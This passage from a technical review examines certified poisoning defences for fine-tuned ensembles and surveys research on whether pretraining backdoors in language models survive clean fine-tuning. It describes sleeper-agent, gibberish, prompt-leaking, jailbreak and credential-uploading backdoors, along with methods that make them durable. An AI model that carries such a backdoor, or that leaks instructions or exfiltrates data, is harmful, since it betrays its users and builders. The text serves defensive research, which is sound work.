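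Certified accuracy is a better measure. It is the share of test inputs on which an ensemble is both right and certified at a given radius, and Levine and Feizi report it throughout. The 500 untouched copies have a certified accuracy of 40% at every radius up to the maximum. Fine-tuning has improved on the base model at a given radius only if the fine-tuned ensemble's certified accuracy there is above 40%.

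For tool-calling, Ghitu and Wicker report the radii and the accuracy separately. At least half of the requests have a radius of 249 or more by their count, and a third of the answers are wrong. The share of requests that are both answered correctly and certified at that level could therefore be from 17% to 67%. Fine-tuning made the ensemble more accurate, but these figures don't show whether its certified accuracy at that level is better than the 40% the base model gets without fine-tuning.

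Sosnin and colleagues compare the accuracy they can guarantee after fine-tuning with the accuracy of the original model. In one experiment, they pretrained a classifier on retinal scans, leaving out the rarest disease, and then fine-tuned it on batches of 6,000 scans, half of which showed that disease. Once the attacker could alter about 500 scans in a batch by more than 0.02 per pixel, the guaranteed accuracy fell below that of the original model. The fine-tuned model might still have been much better in practice, but a user relying only on the guarantee would have had no reason to fine-tune.

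A base model can also raise the radius in an entirely respectable way, by helping each voter learn from fewer examples. The Lethal Dose Conjecture of Wang and colleagues describes the connection. Suppose the most efficient possible learner needs $n$ clean examples to get a particular input right. According to the conjecture, no defence trained on $N$ examples can then tolerate more than about

$$\Theta\!\left(\frac{N}{n}\right)$$

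poisoned ones, where $\Theta$ means "up to a constant factor". The intuition is that if one example in every $n$ is poisoned, any group of $n$ examples will contain about one bad one on average, and the learner no longer has enough clean data to go on.

Deep Partition Aggregation comes within a constant factor of this limit. With $N/n$ shards of $n$ examples, each voter has just enough data to be accurate, and the attacker has to corrupt a fixed fraction of the $N/n$ voters. For example, if there are 50,000 fine-tuning examples and each voter needs 1,000, there can be 50 voters and the certified radius is at most 24. If a good base model lets each voter train on only 100 examples, there can be 500 voters and the radius is at most 249.

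Wang and colleagues proved the conjecture for three idealised problems and proposed it as a general rule. In the easiest, the inputs fall into $k$ clusters and the learner only has to learn each cluster's label. This takes on the order of $k$ examples, and poisoning about one example in $k$ defeats any defence. They describe this problem as classification with "a pre-trained, perfect feature extractor", which is roughly what a builder hopes a base model will be. In the hardest, the learner must memorise every input separately, so the number of examples needed grows with the number of possible inputs. In the third, the classes form overlapping clouds of points, and the number of examples needed grows as the clouds get harder to tell apart.

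Their experiments made the voters more efficient by training them on altered copies of the images. This roughly doubled the number of poisoned examples the ensemble could tolerate on CIFAR-10 and more than tripled it on a dataset of traffic signs, at similar accuracy. Pretraining probably has the same effect. This is an inference, but Levine and Feizi's results for shared features fit it well. With 250 voters on CIFAR-10, the median radius was 5 inserted or deleted images without shared features and 124 changed labels, out of a possible 125, with them. The comparison isn't fair, because the two radii count different kinds of changes. Still, the same switch on handwritten digits, with 1,200 voters, only raised the median from 448 to 485. Voters trained from scratch were already fairly accurate on digits, so the shared features helped less.

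The conjecture does not account for answers the base model would have given whatever the fine-tuning data. Its formal version covers only learners whose predictions in the cluster problem swap when two labels are swapped throughout the training set. A language model pretrained on millions of film reviews may not meet this condition, since it may still call praise "positive" after fine-tuning on a hundred examples with the labels reversed.

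A builder who wants to know which kind of help the base model gives could count how many of the $k$ votes it would have cast for the winning answer without fine-tuning. This test is inferred from the vote-counting argument and is not established. For each test input, the builder would run the base model with the same prompt and settings as the voters and check whether it gives the winning answer. If the settings involve no randomness, one run is enough, and the base model accounts for either all $k$ votes or none. Otherwise, the builder would run it $k$ times with the voters' random seeds and count the runs that give the winning answer. The builder could then report the radii separately for inputs where the base model already gave the winning answer and inputs where it did not.

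Suppose the base model of the film-review ensemble already classifies "This movie is great" as positive. Sixty untouched copies would vote "positive" unanimously, and after fine-tuning 55 still do. For a subtler review, suppose the base model predicts "mixed", while 55 of the fine-tuned voters predict "positive" and the other five still predict "mixed". All 55 positive votes are then due to the fine-tuning data. The certified radius is 24 in both cases, but only the second case provides much evidence of what the voters learned from their shards.

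A high count doesn't prove that the voters depend on the base model. A voter may agree with the base model because both are right, and might have learned the answer from its shard anyway. A low count doesn't rule out dependence on the base model either. OLMo may have scored only 40% on tool-calling partly because its answers weren't in the expected format, in which case most of the fine-tuned voters' knowledge could still come from pretraining. The builder also can't run the count on triggered inputs without knowing the trigger.

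Ghitu and Wicker's results are mixed on whether sharing a base model makes voters agree. When they trained only the last three layers of each voter and left the rest of the base model unchanged, the median radius fell from 249 to 163, so changing less of the base model didn't produce more agreement. In the preference-training experiment, however, later parts of a reply were easier to certify than earlier ones. They found that the voters tended to fall back on stock refusals such as "I am sorry, I can't help you", especially when shards were small. The large radii for those later parts reflect this shared habit more than anything the voters learned separately.

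### Is a guarantee for the fine-tuning data alone worth having?

There is a good case for certificates taking the base model on trust. If a proof fully covers attackers who can reach only the fine-tuning data, the builder can spend the remaining effort on the base model, and one careful examination of a popular base model can serve everyone who builds on it. The proof also stays valid if better evidence about the base model turns up later.

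The argument against taking the base model on trust is that attackers can choose what to poison. If 500 voters make the fine-tuning data hard to attack, the base model becomes the obvious target, and a single successful attack there reaches every voter. The word "certified" may also persuade users that poisoning as a whole has been dealt with. And if much of a radius of 249 comes from the base model, the builder is reporting a large radius that depends on the one component nobody checked.

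Privacy researchers have a very similar dispute. Differential privacy guarantees that a trained model depends very little on any one person's record. Adding or removing the record changes the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of $e^{\varepsilon}$, apart from a small chance of failure, and a smaller $\varepsilon$ means stronger privacy. Training with this guarantee usually makes a model much less accurate, so many researchers start from a model pretrained on public web data and apply differential privacy only to the fine-tuning.

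Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini (2022), in *Position*, criticise this practice but also show why it is attractive. On ImageNet, the best private training from scratch reached about 39% accuracy at $\varepsilon=8$, while a model pretrained on four billion web images reached 87% at $\varepsilon=1$, a stronger privacy guarantee. Supporters argue that the pretrained model has never seen the sensitive records, so using it does not reduce the privacy of the people in them.

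Tramèr and colleagues accept that the resulting guarantee is "rigorous and precise". They object to calling the finished model privacy-preserving, because the people in the pretraining data get "absolutely no privacy". Web data include things that people posted for a narrow purpose, or that others posted about them. If the model leaks someone's details, that person can be told only that the details weren't in the dataset considered worth protecting. If a certified ensemble gave a user a backdoored answer, the explanation would be similar, that the poison was in pretraining data the certificate didn't cover.

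They also ask whether some benchmarks involve any private learning. Every class in CIFAR-10 has an identical label in ImageNet, so a model pretrained on ImageNet has learned to recognise cats and aeroplanes before the private fine-tuning starts. At the extreme, a model used without any fine-tuning has perfect privacy, with $\varepsilon=0$, because it learns nothing from the data that the guarantee protects. The 500 untouched copies of OLMo get a perfect score for the same reason.

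The remedy in both fields is to test on tasks the pretrained model can't already do. Tramèr and colleagues give the example of a medical-image dataset on which one large pretrained model was right 59.6% of the time without fine-tuning, only slightly better than guessing. A certificate for a specialised task like that would show much more about the fine-tuning than one for film reviews.

Their advice to state clearly what the guarantee covers also applies to fine-tuned ensembles. An honest claim would identify the exact base model, for instance by a hash of its weights, and say that the certified number of changes applies only to the fine-tuning data.

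The comparison fails because the two guarantees have different purposes. People who contribute records to a fine-tuning dataset don't want the finished model to reveal those records, and differential privacy can promise this for any base model. The same bound would hold even if an attacker designed the base model to expose the records, as long as the attacker hadn't seen them beforehand. Leaks from the pretraining data are harmful, but they don't remove the protection promised to the contributors.

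A vote certificate also holds for any base model, but it guarantees only that the answer will stay the same. No proof about the fine-tuning data can guarantee that the answer is right for every base model. The certificate for "negative" on the "cf" film review is valid, but it doesn't help someone who wants the right answer.

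## Judging whether a pretraining backdoor survives fine-tuning

If an ensemble's base model has a backdoor, the ensemble's response to a triggered input depends on how much of the backdoor clean fine-tuning removes. No theorem settles this, so the evidence comes from experiments in which researchers plant a backdoor with a known trigger, train the model further on clean data, and measure the attack success rate again. A builder who has downloaded a model can't run this test because they don't know the trigger, or even whether there is one, so they have to judge from experiments where the trigger was known.

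An attack success rate can mislead unless it is compared with results for the same inputs without the trigger, or for a clean model that has had the same fine-tuning. In *Poison-then-Hide*, Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned backdoored image models to detect tumours in tissue samples. By the usual measure, one older attack still succeeded on 57% of triggered images. But the attacker's target answer was "no tumour", which was already correct for many of those images. Among images that did show a tumour, the trigger changed the model's answer to "no tumour" in only 2%.

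### Poisoned pretraining data

In October 2024, Zhang, Rando and colleagues published the first direct test of whether a pretraining backdoor survives fine-tuning, *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*. They pretrained language models from scratch in five sizes, from 600 million to 7 billion parameters, whereas earlier studies had imitated pretraining attacks by fine-tuning finished models on poisoned data. They trained each model on 100 billion tokens, with poison making up 0.1% of the tokens and placed at random positions. They estimate that an attacker could poison up to 0.27% of a typical open corpus by tampering with Wikipedia alone.

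They then turned the models into chatbots using clean data, first with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate good replies, and then with a preference training method called direct preference optimisation (DPO). An attack counted as persistent if it still had a measurable effect after both stages, compared with models trained without the poison.

Three of the four attacks persisted. The most durable was denial of service, in which the trigger makes the model produce gibberish. After both stages, the poisoned models responded with gibberish to as many as 100% of triggered prompts. Without the trigger, their output was indistinguishable from that of clean models. In the second attack, the trigger makes the model repeat the text it has received, which in a deployed system could include private instructions. This extracted more of the text than a hand-written request did from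 clean models in models above one billion parameters, but was slightly less effective in the smallest model.

The third persistent attack made the models favour a particular product or a false fact whenever anyone asked about it. It has no trigger, so it isn't a backdoor in the sense used here. An ensemble built on such a model would be wrong on ordinary inputs too, where a builder might notice the errors.

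The fourth attack was a jailbreak, meant to make the model comply with harmful requests when it saw the trigger. After fine-tuning, the poisoned models were not consistently less safe than the clean ones. The trigger still often made replies incoherent, but a safety classifier doesn't count incoherent text as harmful. Zhang and colleagues suggest that their models may have been too weak to write a coherent harmful reply. The experiment is good evidence that the jailbreak failed, but poor evidence that fine-tuning erased the trigger.

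The denial-of-service attack worked about as well with 0.01% of the tokens poisoned as with 0.1%. The backdoor still clearly persisted at 0.001%, or one million tokens, but did not clearly persist at 0.0001%.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that larger models did not take more poisoned documents to backdoor, even though they trained on more text. They pretrained 72 models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters, generally with about 20 tokens of text per parameter, and tried to plant a denial-of-service backdoor using 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. At every size, 250 documents were enough and 100 were not. The largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of its training tokens.

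This result covers only whether a backdoor can be planted, because Souly and colleagues measured those 72 models at the end of pretraining and never fine-tuned them. Their 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, between the one million that left a lasting backdoor in the earlier experiments and the 100,000 that did not clearly do so. It is an open question whether a backdoor from 250 documents would survive even the fairly short post-training used in those experiments.

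They did study survival in separate, smaller experiments, shown below. Three of these included fine-tuning on clean data.

| Model | Backdoor and how it got in | Clean training afterwards | Attack success afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 72 models, 600 million to 13 billion parameters | Gibberish, from pretraining | None | Not measured |
| Pythia-6.9B | Switch from English to German, from resumed pretraining | At least 1,700 more steps of pretraining | Fell slowly from about 100% |
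| Pythia-6.9B | Same | Fine-tuning on German questions with English answers | Near 0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Switch from English to German, from fine-tuning | Fine-tuning on at least 100 examples of the same kind | Below 30% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Compliance with harmful requests, from the start of fine-tuning | Fine-tuning on 100,000 harmless examples | Near 0% |

Continued pretraining weakened the language-switching backdoor at different speeds, depending on how the poison was mixed into the data. All the versions started at about 100% success, so a backdoor's initial strength was a poor predictor of its durability. In a related run, clean pretraining weakened the backdoor but also made it harder to find by accident, because the model stopped responding to phrases that merely resembled the trigger.

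The near-zero result for Pythia is less reassuring than it looks because the fine-tuning examples taught the exact opposite of what the backdoor did. They showed the model answering German questions in English. A builder would have to know that the backdoor involved German to assemble such examples, and a shard of film reviews or tool requests wouldn't contain them.

The Llama test is more encouraging for a builder, because its clean data did not target the backdoor. Even in much shorter runs, of 1,000 or 10,000 examples in total, poison placed at the start of fine-tuning was mostly ineffective by the end. Still, 1,000 examples is ten times the size of a shard in Ghitu and Wicker's tool-calling ensemble, and the poison was added during fine-tuning, not pretraining. Souly and colleagues say they have not assessed whether backdoors survive realistic post-training.

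### Backdoors in a finished model

A backdoor that an attacker has tested in a finished model may be more durable than one from a few planted web pages. The best-known evidence is Sleeper Agents, a 2024 study by Hubinger and colleagues. As Souly and colleagues describe it, backdoors in a language model from Anthropic's Claude family persisted through standard safety training, particularly in larger models. Those backdoors came from fine-tuning on a large amount of malicious data after pretraining.

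*Large Language Models Can Verbatim Reproduce Long Malicious Sequences* (2025) reports that benign fine-tuning weakened but did not fully remove backdoors that made a language model output a fixed key of up to 100 characters.

Wen, Russinovich and colleagues (2026), in *MetaBackdoor*, measured how often a backdoor still worked after fine-tuning on an unrelated task. Their language model reveals its operator's private instructions when the input exceeds a certain length, with no trigger word. They planted this behaviour with poisoned fine-tuning data rather than by editing weights directly, but anyone who downloads the model has the same problem either way. Before further training, the model leaked the correct instructions in every test once the input was a few tokens past the threshold. After clean fine-tuning to sort news articles by topic, it still did so about 40% of the time.

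The fine-tuned model sorted news with 91.55% accuracy, compared with 91.68% for a model fine-tuned from a clean base, a difference too small to raise suspicion. This result covers only one backdoor and one later task, so it doesn't establish 40% as a typical rate for risk estimates.

Testing for the attacker's original output can also miss a surviving backdoor when the new task has different answers. In *The Ripple Effect*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2025) planted backdoors in four older language models: BERT, BART, GPT-2 and T5. In one case, the word "Trump" made BERT classify any film review as negative. They then froze the base model and trained only a new output layer to sort encyclopedia entries into 14 categories. The model put 99.88% of triggered entries into "Animal", compared with 6% of entries without the trigger. It isn't surprising that the trigger still worked, since the base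 model hadn't changed. But the example shows why a builder with a suspected trigger should compare all the answers with and without it, not just look for the one the attacker wanted.

The highest survival rates after ordinary fine-tuning come from other kinds of model. In *Inject Once Survive Later*, Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) studied models that turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements. The trigger was an everyday object, such as a blue mug. After clean fine-tuning, their backdoor's success rate averaged 95.3% on simulated tasks, compared with 31.7% for an earlier attack called BadVLA. On a real robot arm, the figures were 79.8% and 36.6%.

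Those percentages measure how far the trigger reduces the robot's success at its task, relative to a clean model, so the robot doesn't have to make a particular harmful movement for the attack to score highly. The figures for the real arm are also based on few successes, because even the clean model completed only 29% of its attempts.

Zhou and colleagues then compared three versions of the backdoor in the same robot model. After fine-tuning, the backdoor's success rate was 95.3% when it was in the parts that fine-tuning changed least, 42.2% when it was spread over the whole model, and 10.8% when it was in the parts that changed most. The explanation should apply to language models too, since fine-tuning can remove a backdoor only by changing weights that the backdoor depends on. But the experiments did not include text models, where the size of the effect could be quite different.

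Survival rates in image models also vary too much to quote a single figure. Li, Wang and colleagues, in *Dormant Backdoor* (2026), tested a simple attack called BadNets on an image model that users then fine-tuned on clean data with LoRA. When the attacker and the user had different classes from the same dataset, the attack's success rate after fine-tuning was between 69% and 99%, depending on the dataset. When the attacker had only ImageNet and the user had another dataset, it was between 4% and 64%. A more specialised attack, BadCLIP, stayed between 68% and 99% throughout. All these tests used the same model and tuning method.

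Ordinary triggers did much worse under distillation, in which a new model (the student) is trained to imitate the answers of an existing one (the teacher). In *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) distilled image classifiers using clean ImageNet photographs. Four standard triggers had success rates of 96% to 100% in the teachers and under 1% in the students. This strong negative result doesn't transfer directly to voters, which start as exact copies of their base model. A student doesn't start from the teacher's weights, and its training doesn't include the teacher's responses to the trigger.

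Even distillation failed to remove the backdoor when the trigger was a pattern that already occurred in clean photographs. The trigger's success rate in the students was then between 95% and 99%, though it fell to zero when the clean data left out the attacker's target class. Clean data can therefore preserve a backdoor if they contain something close enough to the trigger.

### Poison in both the base model and the shards

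In the cases discussed so far, all the training data after the backdoor was inserted were clean. An attacker might instead poison an ensemble twice, first through the base model and then through some of the shards. The closest experiment is in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (Sanderson, Wang and colleagues, 2026), although both rounds of poisoning came after pretraining.

The experiments used language models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. The supervised fine-tuning data had 24,500 examples, including 4,500 refusals of harmful requests. Poisoning 2% of the refusals, or 90 examples, was enough to make the models comply with more than 90% of harmful requests that contained the trigger. Clean preference training then reduced the attack's success rate to nearly zero at every model size. Both DPO and PPO, which first trains a separate model to score replies, had this effect.

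The result changed when the preference data was also poisoned. In the smallest model, poisoning 0.5% of the refusals (22 or 23 examples) and 1% of the preference pairs gave a 100% success rate. Poisoning only the refusals gave 0%, even when 4% of them were poisoned. Poisoning only the preference pairs required 2% of them to reach 100%. A backdoor that clean training would have made undetectable thus halved the poison needed at the next stage. With PPO, neither amount worked alone, but the two together succeeded in the larger models.

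Sanderson and colleagues conclude that clean preference training deactivates the first backdoor without eliminating it. Their main experiments don't quite establish that. The runs that reached 100% had no clean training between the two doses, so the second dose may have preserved the backdoor instead of reviving it. In one test, they put clean DPO between poisoned supervised fine-tuning and poisoned PPO, and the backdoor did not come back.

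That negative result matters for ensembles because publishers often do clean post-training after pretraining, before the builder fine-tunes on shards. The combined effect also seems to depend on both doses using the same trigger. When Sanderson and colleagues used a different trigger in each stage, the later one dominated and the earlier one had little or no effect.

Even if a few poisoned examples in a shard can reactivate a backdoor inherited from the base model, the certified radius stays the same, because the proof already assumes that each changed example flips its voter.

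The dormant backdoor can erode the robustness that an ensemble shows beyond its radius. For example, clean fine-tuning might suppress the backdoor in the earlier ensemble of 60 voters, so that 55 now answer "positive" and 5 answer "mixed" on the film review with "cf" in front. An attacker would then have to flip 28 voters to make "negative" win.

If the base model has no backdoor, flipping each voter could take dozens of poisoned examples. Souly and colleagues needed between 50 and 90 to get GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch languages on more than 80% of triggered questions, whether the dataset had 1,000 examples or 100,000. At 50 per voter, an attacker would need 1,400 to flip 28 voters. If one example per voter were enough to activate a backdoor already in the base model, the attacker would need only 28, each in a different shard. The certificate correctly rules out success with 27 changes in both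 cases, but the margin of safety beyond that is large with the clean base model and almost zero with the backdoored one.

These numbers are only an illustration, since nobody has measured how many examples it takes to reactivate a suppressed backdoor in a voter. But they show why a builder should be careful with attack tests like Ghitu and Wicker's, in which voting withstood far more poison than the certificate covered, because the margin may be much smaller on a backdoored base model than in a test on a clean one.

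### Backdoors that clean fine-tuning activates

To reactivate a backdoor by poisoning the fine-tuning shards, an attacker needs at least one poisoned example for each ensemble member. But ordinary fine-tuning on clean data activates some backdoors without any poisoned examples.

*Watch your steps* (2025) showed that a language model can be compromised so that it behaves normally until a user fine-tunes it, and then behaves harmfully. The attack worked with instruction tuning, distillation and DPO, and across different datasets and lengths of training.

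An attack's success can depend on the user's choice of fine-tuning data even if its designers did not have fine-tuning in mind. *All-in-One* (2026) reports tests of two versions of such an attack in Llama-3.1-8B. Fine-tuning all the weights on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, activated both versions within 100 steps, with success rates of 71% and 93% that remained high after 1,500 steps. On CodeAlpaca, a set of programming exercises, one version never activated, and the other reached 14% after 200 steps but was back at zero after 400. The paper does not establish what kind of data reliably activates the attack, so a builder can't use these results to pick a safe dataset.

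The remaining evidence comes from image models. In tests on five datasets, the backdoor designed by Li and colleagues had a success rate below 1% before clean fine-tuning with LoRA and above 99% afterwards. The attacker needed no knowledge of the user's dataset.

A backdoor is harder to preserve when the user fine-tunes every weight. Jin and colleagues found that the success rates of earlier attacks of this kind often fell to between 1% and 3% under full fine-tuning. Their own attack reached up to 97%, but it requires the attacker to anticipate the user's kind of task, and they don't claim that it works on unrelated tasks.

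A pretraining backdoor that becomes active only after fine-tuning defeats an ensemble without using any of the attacker's budget. Suppose all 60 shards of film reviews are clean, and fine-tuning activates the backdoor in every voter. On a triggered review, the vote for "negative" is 60 to 0 and the certified radius is 29, although nobody has changed any fine-tuning examples. Inspecting the shards would find nothing wrong. Testing the base model would also miss the backdoor, even with the right trigger, because the backdoor is not yet active. Any search for backdoors therefore has to include the fine-tuned voters. Different shards might activate the backdoor in some voters and not others, and whether they do has to be measured.

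### Predicting survival from incomplete evidence

A backdoor seems less likely to survive fine-tuning when the clean data contradict its behaviour. Refusal training removed jailbreak backdoors in experiments by Zhang and colleagues and by Sanderson and colleagues, and training on English answers removed a switch to German. Backdoors that produce gibberish or leak prompts, which ordinary fine-tuning examples don't address, lasted better. This pattern is inferred from a handful of experiments, and Sleeper Agents is a partial exception because its backdoors withstood safety training. A builder's shards are unlikely to contradict a backdoor the builder doesn't know about.

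A backdoor is also more likely to survive when fine-tuning changes the model only slightly. A hundred examples will usually change it less than the thousands used in most of these experiments, and the choice between LoRA and full fine-tuning also matters. The BadNets results suggest that a backdoor generally survives better when the attacker's data resemble the fine-tuning data. Fine-tuning a popular base model for a common task, such as sentiment classification, is therefore riskier than fine-tuning for an obscure task that no attacker had in mind.

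The attacker's preparation can matter more than all of this. In the simulated robot tests, survival rates ranged from 8% for an old attack to 95% for one designed to survive fine-tuning. An attacker who uploads a finished model can even simulate the user's fine-tuning beforehand. It is safer to assume that any backdoor in a model from an unknown publisher will survive, whatever the average survival rate for older attacks.

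The largest gap in the evidence is scale. The only experiments that followed poison from pretraining through both supervised and preference training used models of up to 7 billion parameters and 100 billion training tokens. The largest Llama 3 corpus has 150 times as many tokens. Larger models leaked more text in Zhang and colleagues' tests, and Sleeper Agents found that backdoors persisted more in larger models, but the other pretraining attacks showed no clear pattern with size.

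Commercial models also go through much longer post-training than the models in these experiments, and it may include several rounds of reinforcement learning. That could remove more backdoors, or make the surviving ones harder to detect. None of the experiments followed a backdoor through all the stages it would pass through to reach a real ensemble: a full pretraining run, the publisher's complete post-training, and fine-tuning on a shard of 100 examples.

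The planted behaviours are mostly simple ones that researchers can score automatically, such as gibberish or a change of language. Souly and colleagues suggest future work on backdoors that make an AI agent take harmful actions in particular situations. For the tool-calling ensemble, a backdoor that selects the wrong tool would be more relevant than one that produces gibberish, but there is little evidence on whether poisoned pretraining data could plant a wrong-tool backdoor that survives fine-tuning.

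Zhang and colleagues propose that developers deliberately include harmless backdoors in large pretraining runs and measure what remains of them at the end. A builder can do something similar on a small scale by planting a harmless backdoor in a copy of the base model and fine-tuning that copy on the real shards. If the test backdoor survives, the builder should expect a real one to survive too. If it disappears, the builder knows that this fine-tuning removes one simple backdoor, but a backdoor designed to withstand fine-tuning might still remain.

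## Choosing shard size and tuning method

A builder can't control whether the base model arrives with a backdoor, but has some control over how much fine-tuning changes that model. The main decisions are how many shards to make, which weights to train and how long to train them. Settings that make a large certified radius easier to achieve also tend to leave the base model almost unchanged.

### More shards, less training for each voter

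The certified radius can't exceed about half the number of voters, so it is at most 9 for 20 voters and 249 for 500. But splitting the same data among more voters leaves each with fewer examples. The tool-calling examples that Ghitu and Wicker split into 500 shards of 100 would make 60 shards of about 830 or 20 shards of 2,500.

Accuracy limits how many shards a builder can use when the ensemble members train from scratch. When Levine and Feizi went from 50 to 100 shards on a traffic-sign dataset, the median certified radius fell from 20 to 4 and the ensemble's accuracy fell from 89% to 56%.

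Shared features removed that limit. Going from 50 to 400 shards lowered the traffic-sign ensemble's accuracy by only about one point and raised its median radius from 25 changed labels to 176. A pretrained language model probably does the same for a fine-tuned ensemble. The builder can use very small shards and still get accurate voters, so they can no longer rely much on a drop in accuracy to show that each voter is learning little from its own data.

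Smaller shards usually also mean fewer training steps. In their preference-training experiment, Ghitu and Wicker kept total computation equal by training the single model for 5,000 steps and each of the 20 voters for 250. Both setups made the same number of passes over each preference pair, but each voter's weights were updated a twentieth as many times, so they had less opportunity to move away from the base model.

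The builder could train each voter for longer, but extra steps may help little without new records. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* on a single coding agent with 7 billion parameters, whose backdoor made it upload a file of credentials to the attacker. Clean fine-tuning for 3,000 steps on 5,000 records of completed programming tasks cut the attack success rate from 100% to 20%. Another 3,100 steps on the same records lowered it only to 17%. Switching to 4,871 new records then cut it to 2% over 3,100 steps, while a parallel run on the old records stayed at 16% for the 800 steps tested.

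This suggests that the number of different examples matters as well as the number of training steps, and a voter with a small shard gets few of either. The evidence is thin because the new records came from failed attempts at the tasks and the old ones from successful attempts, so Zhan and colleagues don't attribute the drop to new data alone.

They also give a simple account of what one clean training step does to a backdoor. Let $L_{\mathrm{bd}}$ be the backdoor loss, which is low when the model readily produces the attacker's output on triggered inputs. Let $G_{\mathrm{bd}}$ be the gradient of that loss and $G_{\mathrm{cl}}$ the gradient of the ordinary loss on clean data. A step with learning rate $\eta$ changes the backdoor loss by approximately

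$$-\eta\, G_{\mathrm{bd}}^{\top} G_{\mathrm{cl}}.$$

If the two gradients point in broadly opposite directions, this is positive and the step weakens the backdoor. If they point in similar directions, clean training strengthens it, at least at first. Zhan and colleagues used this to make a backdoor more durable. Before release, they trained the model to strengthen the backdoor and align the two gradients. After the same 3,000 clean steps, the backdoor still worked on 74% of triggered inputs instead of 20%. So no fixed number of clean steps is safe against an attacker who has planned for them.

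Clean fine-tuning can also make a backdoor work more often at first, instead of steadily weakening it. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, poisoned the pretraining data of models that they later turned into command-line agents. The attack rarely worked straight after pretraining, because the models hadn't yet learned the agent's chat format, which clean fine-tuning then taught them. After that fine-tuning, their most successful attack on a 4-billion-parameter model produced the malicious command at least once in 32 tries on 92% of triggered prompts. A builder who starts from a raw pretrained model might see the same rise, but Ghitu and Wicker's tool-calling voters started from an instruction-tuned model that already knew a chat format.

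### Why LoRA removes less of a backdoor

Ghitu and Wicker fine-tuned every voter with LoRA. Zhao, Gan and colleagues had already found in *Defending Against Weight-Poisoning Backdoor Attacks for Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2024) that LoRA is much worse than full fine-tuning at removing backdoors.

In one study, BERT, RoBERTa (a later variant of BERT) and LLaMA were backdoored using one set of film reviews, then fine-tuned on a clean set called SST-2. With the token "mn" or the sentence "I watched this 3D movie" as the trigger, the attack success rate was 9% to 78% after full fine-tuning, depending on the model and trigger, and 87% to 100% after LoRA. The gap was narrower when the trigger was a type of sentence structure instead of particular words, with rates of 47% to 68% after full fine-tuning and 71% to 79% after LoRA.

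Full fine-tuning lost much of its advantage when the attacker had the user's actual training data. In LLaMA, the sentence trigger worked 99.7% of the time after full fine-tuning in that case, compared with 14% when the attacker used a substitute dataset. Zhao and colleagues also varied several settings of LoRA and similar methods, and only the learning rate markedly affected attack success.

Researchers call it forgetting when further training weakens something a model learned earlier, and the weakening of a backdoor is one case. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024) reports that LoRA generally causes less forgetting than full fine-tuning, and that forgetting tends to get worse with longer training. After continued training on program code, models scored 0.545 on a measure of earlier abilities with full fine-tuning and 0.617 with LoRA. On mathematics, high-rank LoRA caused nearly as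 much forgetting as full fine-tuning. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) reports that LoRA causes less forgetting even when both methods fit the new task equally well, but can cause more at large learning rates.

Full fine-tuning and LoRA both add a change to the original weights, and a LoRA update can be merged into the base weights like any other. Their effects on the backdoor differ because of the size of the change and the directions it acts in, not because full fine-tuning overwrites the backdoor while LoRA leaves it underneath. Clean data contain no triggers, so neither method gets a direct signal to cancel the backdoor. Full fine-tuning may still disturb it by accident because its change is larger and less restricted.

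### The scaling threshold

Luong and Chen (2026), in *Why LoRA Fails to Forget*, worked out how large a LoRA update has to be to outweigh a backdoor. In practice LoRA multiplies its update by a scaling factor, so a layer's new weights are

$$W' = W_{\mathrm{pre}} + s\,\Delta W,\qquad \Delta W = BA,\qquad s=\alpha/r.$$

Here $r$ is the rank of the update, meaning the width of the two thin matrices, and $\alpha$ is a constant that the builder sets. Luong and Chen prove their result for a linear classifier, a single matrix that turns an input of length 1 into one score per label. The right label beats the attacker's label on a triggered input whenever $s$ is greater than

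$$s^{*}=\frac{\rho_{\mathrm{bd}}}{\rho_{\mathrm{eff}}}\cdot\frac{\sigma_{\mathrm{pre}}}{\sigma_{\Delta}}.$$

- $\sigma_{\mathrm{pre}}$ is the largest singular value of the base weights, which is the most they can stretch any input. $\sigma_{\Delta}$ is the same quantity for the update $\Delta W$.
- $\rho_{\mathrm{bd}}$ is the strength of the backdoor. It measures how far the base weights favour the attacker's label on the triggered input, as a fraction of the most they could.
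- $\rho_{\mathrm{eff}}=\rho_{\mathrm{cl}}-\rho_{\mathrm{tr}}$ is the useful part of the update and has to be positive. $\rho_{\mathrm{cl}}$ measures how far the update favours the right label on the clean input, and $\rho_{\mathrm{tr}}$ is the most that adding the trigger can change this. Both are fractions of the most the update could do.

The proof compares two pushes. On the triggered input, the base weights push towards the attacker's label by $\rho_{\mathrm{bd}}\sigma_{\mathrm{pre}}$, and the update pushes towards the right label by at least $s\rho_{\mathrm{eff}}\sigma_{\Delta}$, leaving out a constant that multiplies both. The second push wins once $s$ passes $s^*$. (As printed, Luong and Chen's assumption makes $\rho_{\mathrm{bd}}$ a minimum for the backdoor's strength, whereas the proof needs a maximum. Treating it as the exact strength, as here, resolves this.)

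For an illustration with invented values, let $\sigma_{\mathrm{pre}}=20$, $\sigma_{\Delta}=1$, $\rho_{\mathrm{bd}}=0.3$, $\rho_{\mathrm{cl}}=0.5$ and $\rho_{\mathrm{tr}}=0.1$. Then $\rho_{\mathrm{eff}}=0.4$ and

$$s^{*}=\frac{0.3}{0.4}\times\frac{20}{1}=15.$$

The backdoor has a strength of 6. The update is guaranteed to oppose it with a strength of only 0.8 at $s=2$, but 6.4 at $s=16$, which is just enough to overcome it.

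In the preference-training experiment, Ghitu and Wicker used a rank of 64 and set $\alpha$ to 32 for OLMo, 128 for Gemma and 64 for Qwen, so $\alpha/r$ was 0.5, 2 and 1. All three are far below 15, but since that figure comes from made-up numbers, a better comparison is with the settings that Luong and Chen took from Zhao and colleagues, where $\alpha/r$ was 2 for BERT and RoBERTa and 1 for LLaMA. At these ordinary values, LoRA left backdoors working on 87% to 100% of triggered film reviews. For tool-calling, Ghitu and Wicker give a rank of 8 but no value for $\alpha$.

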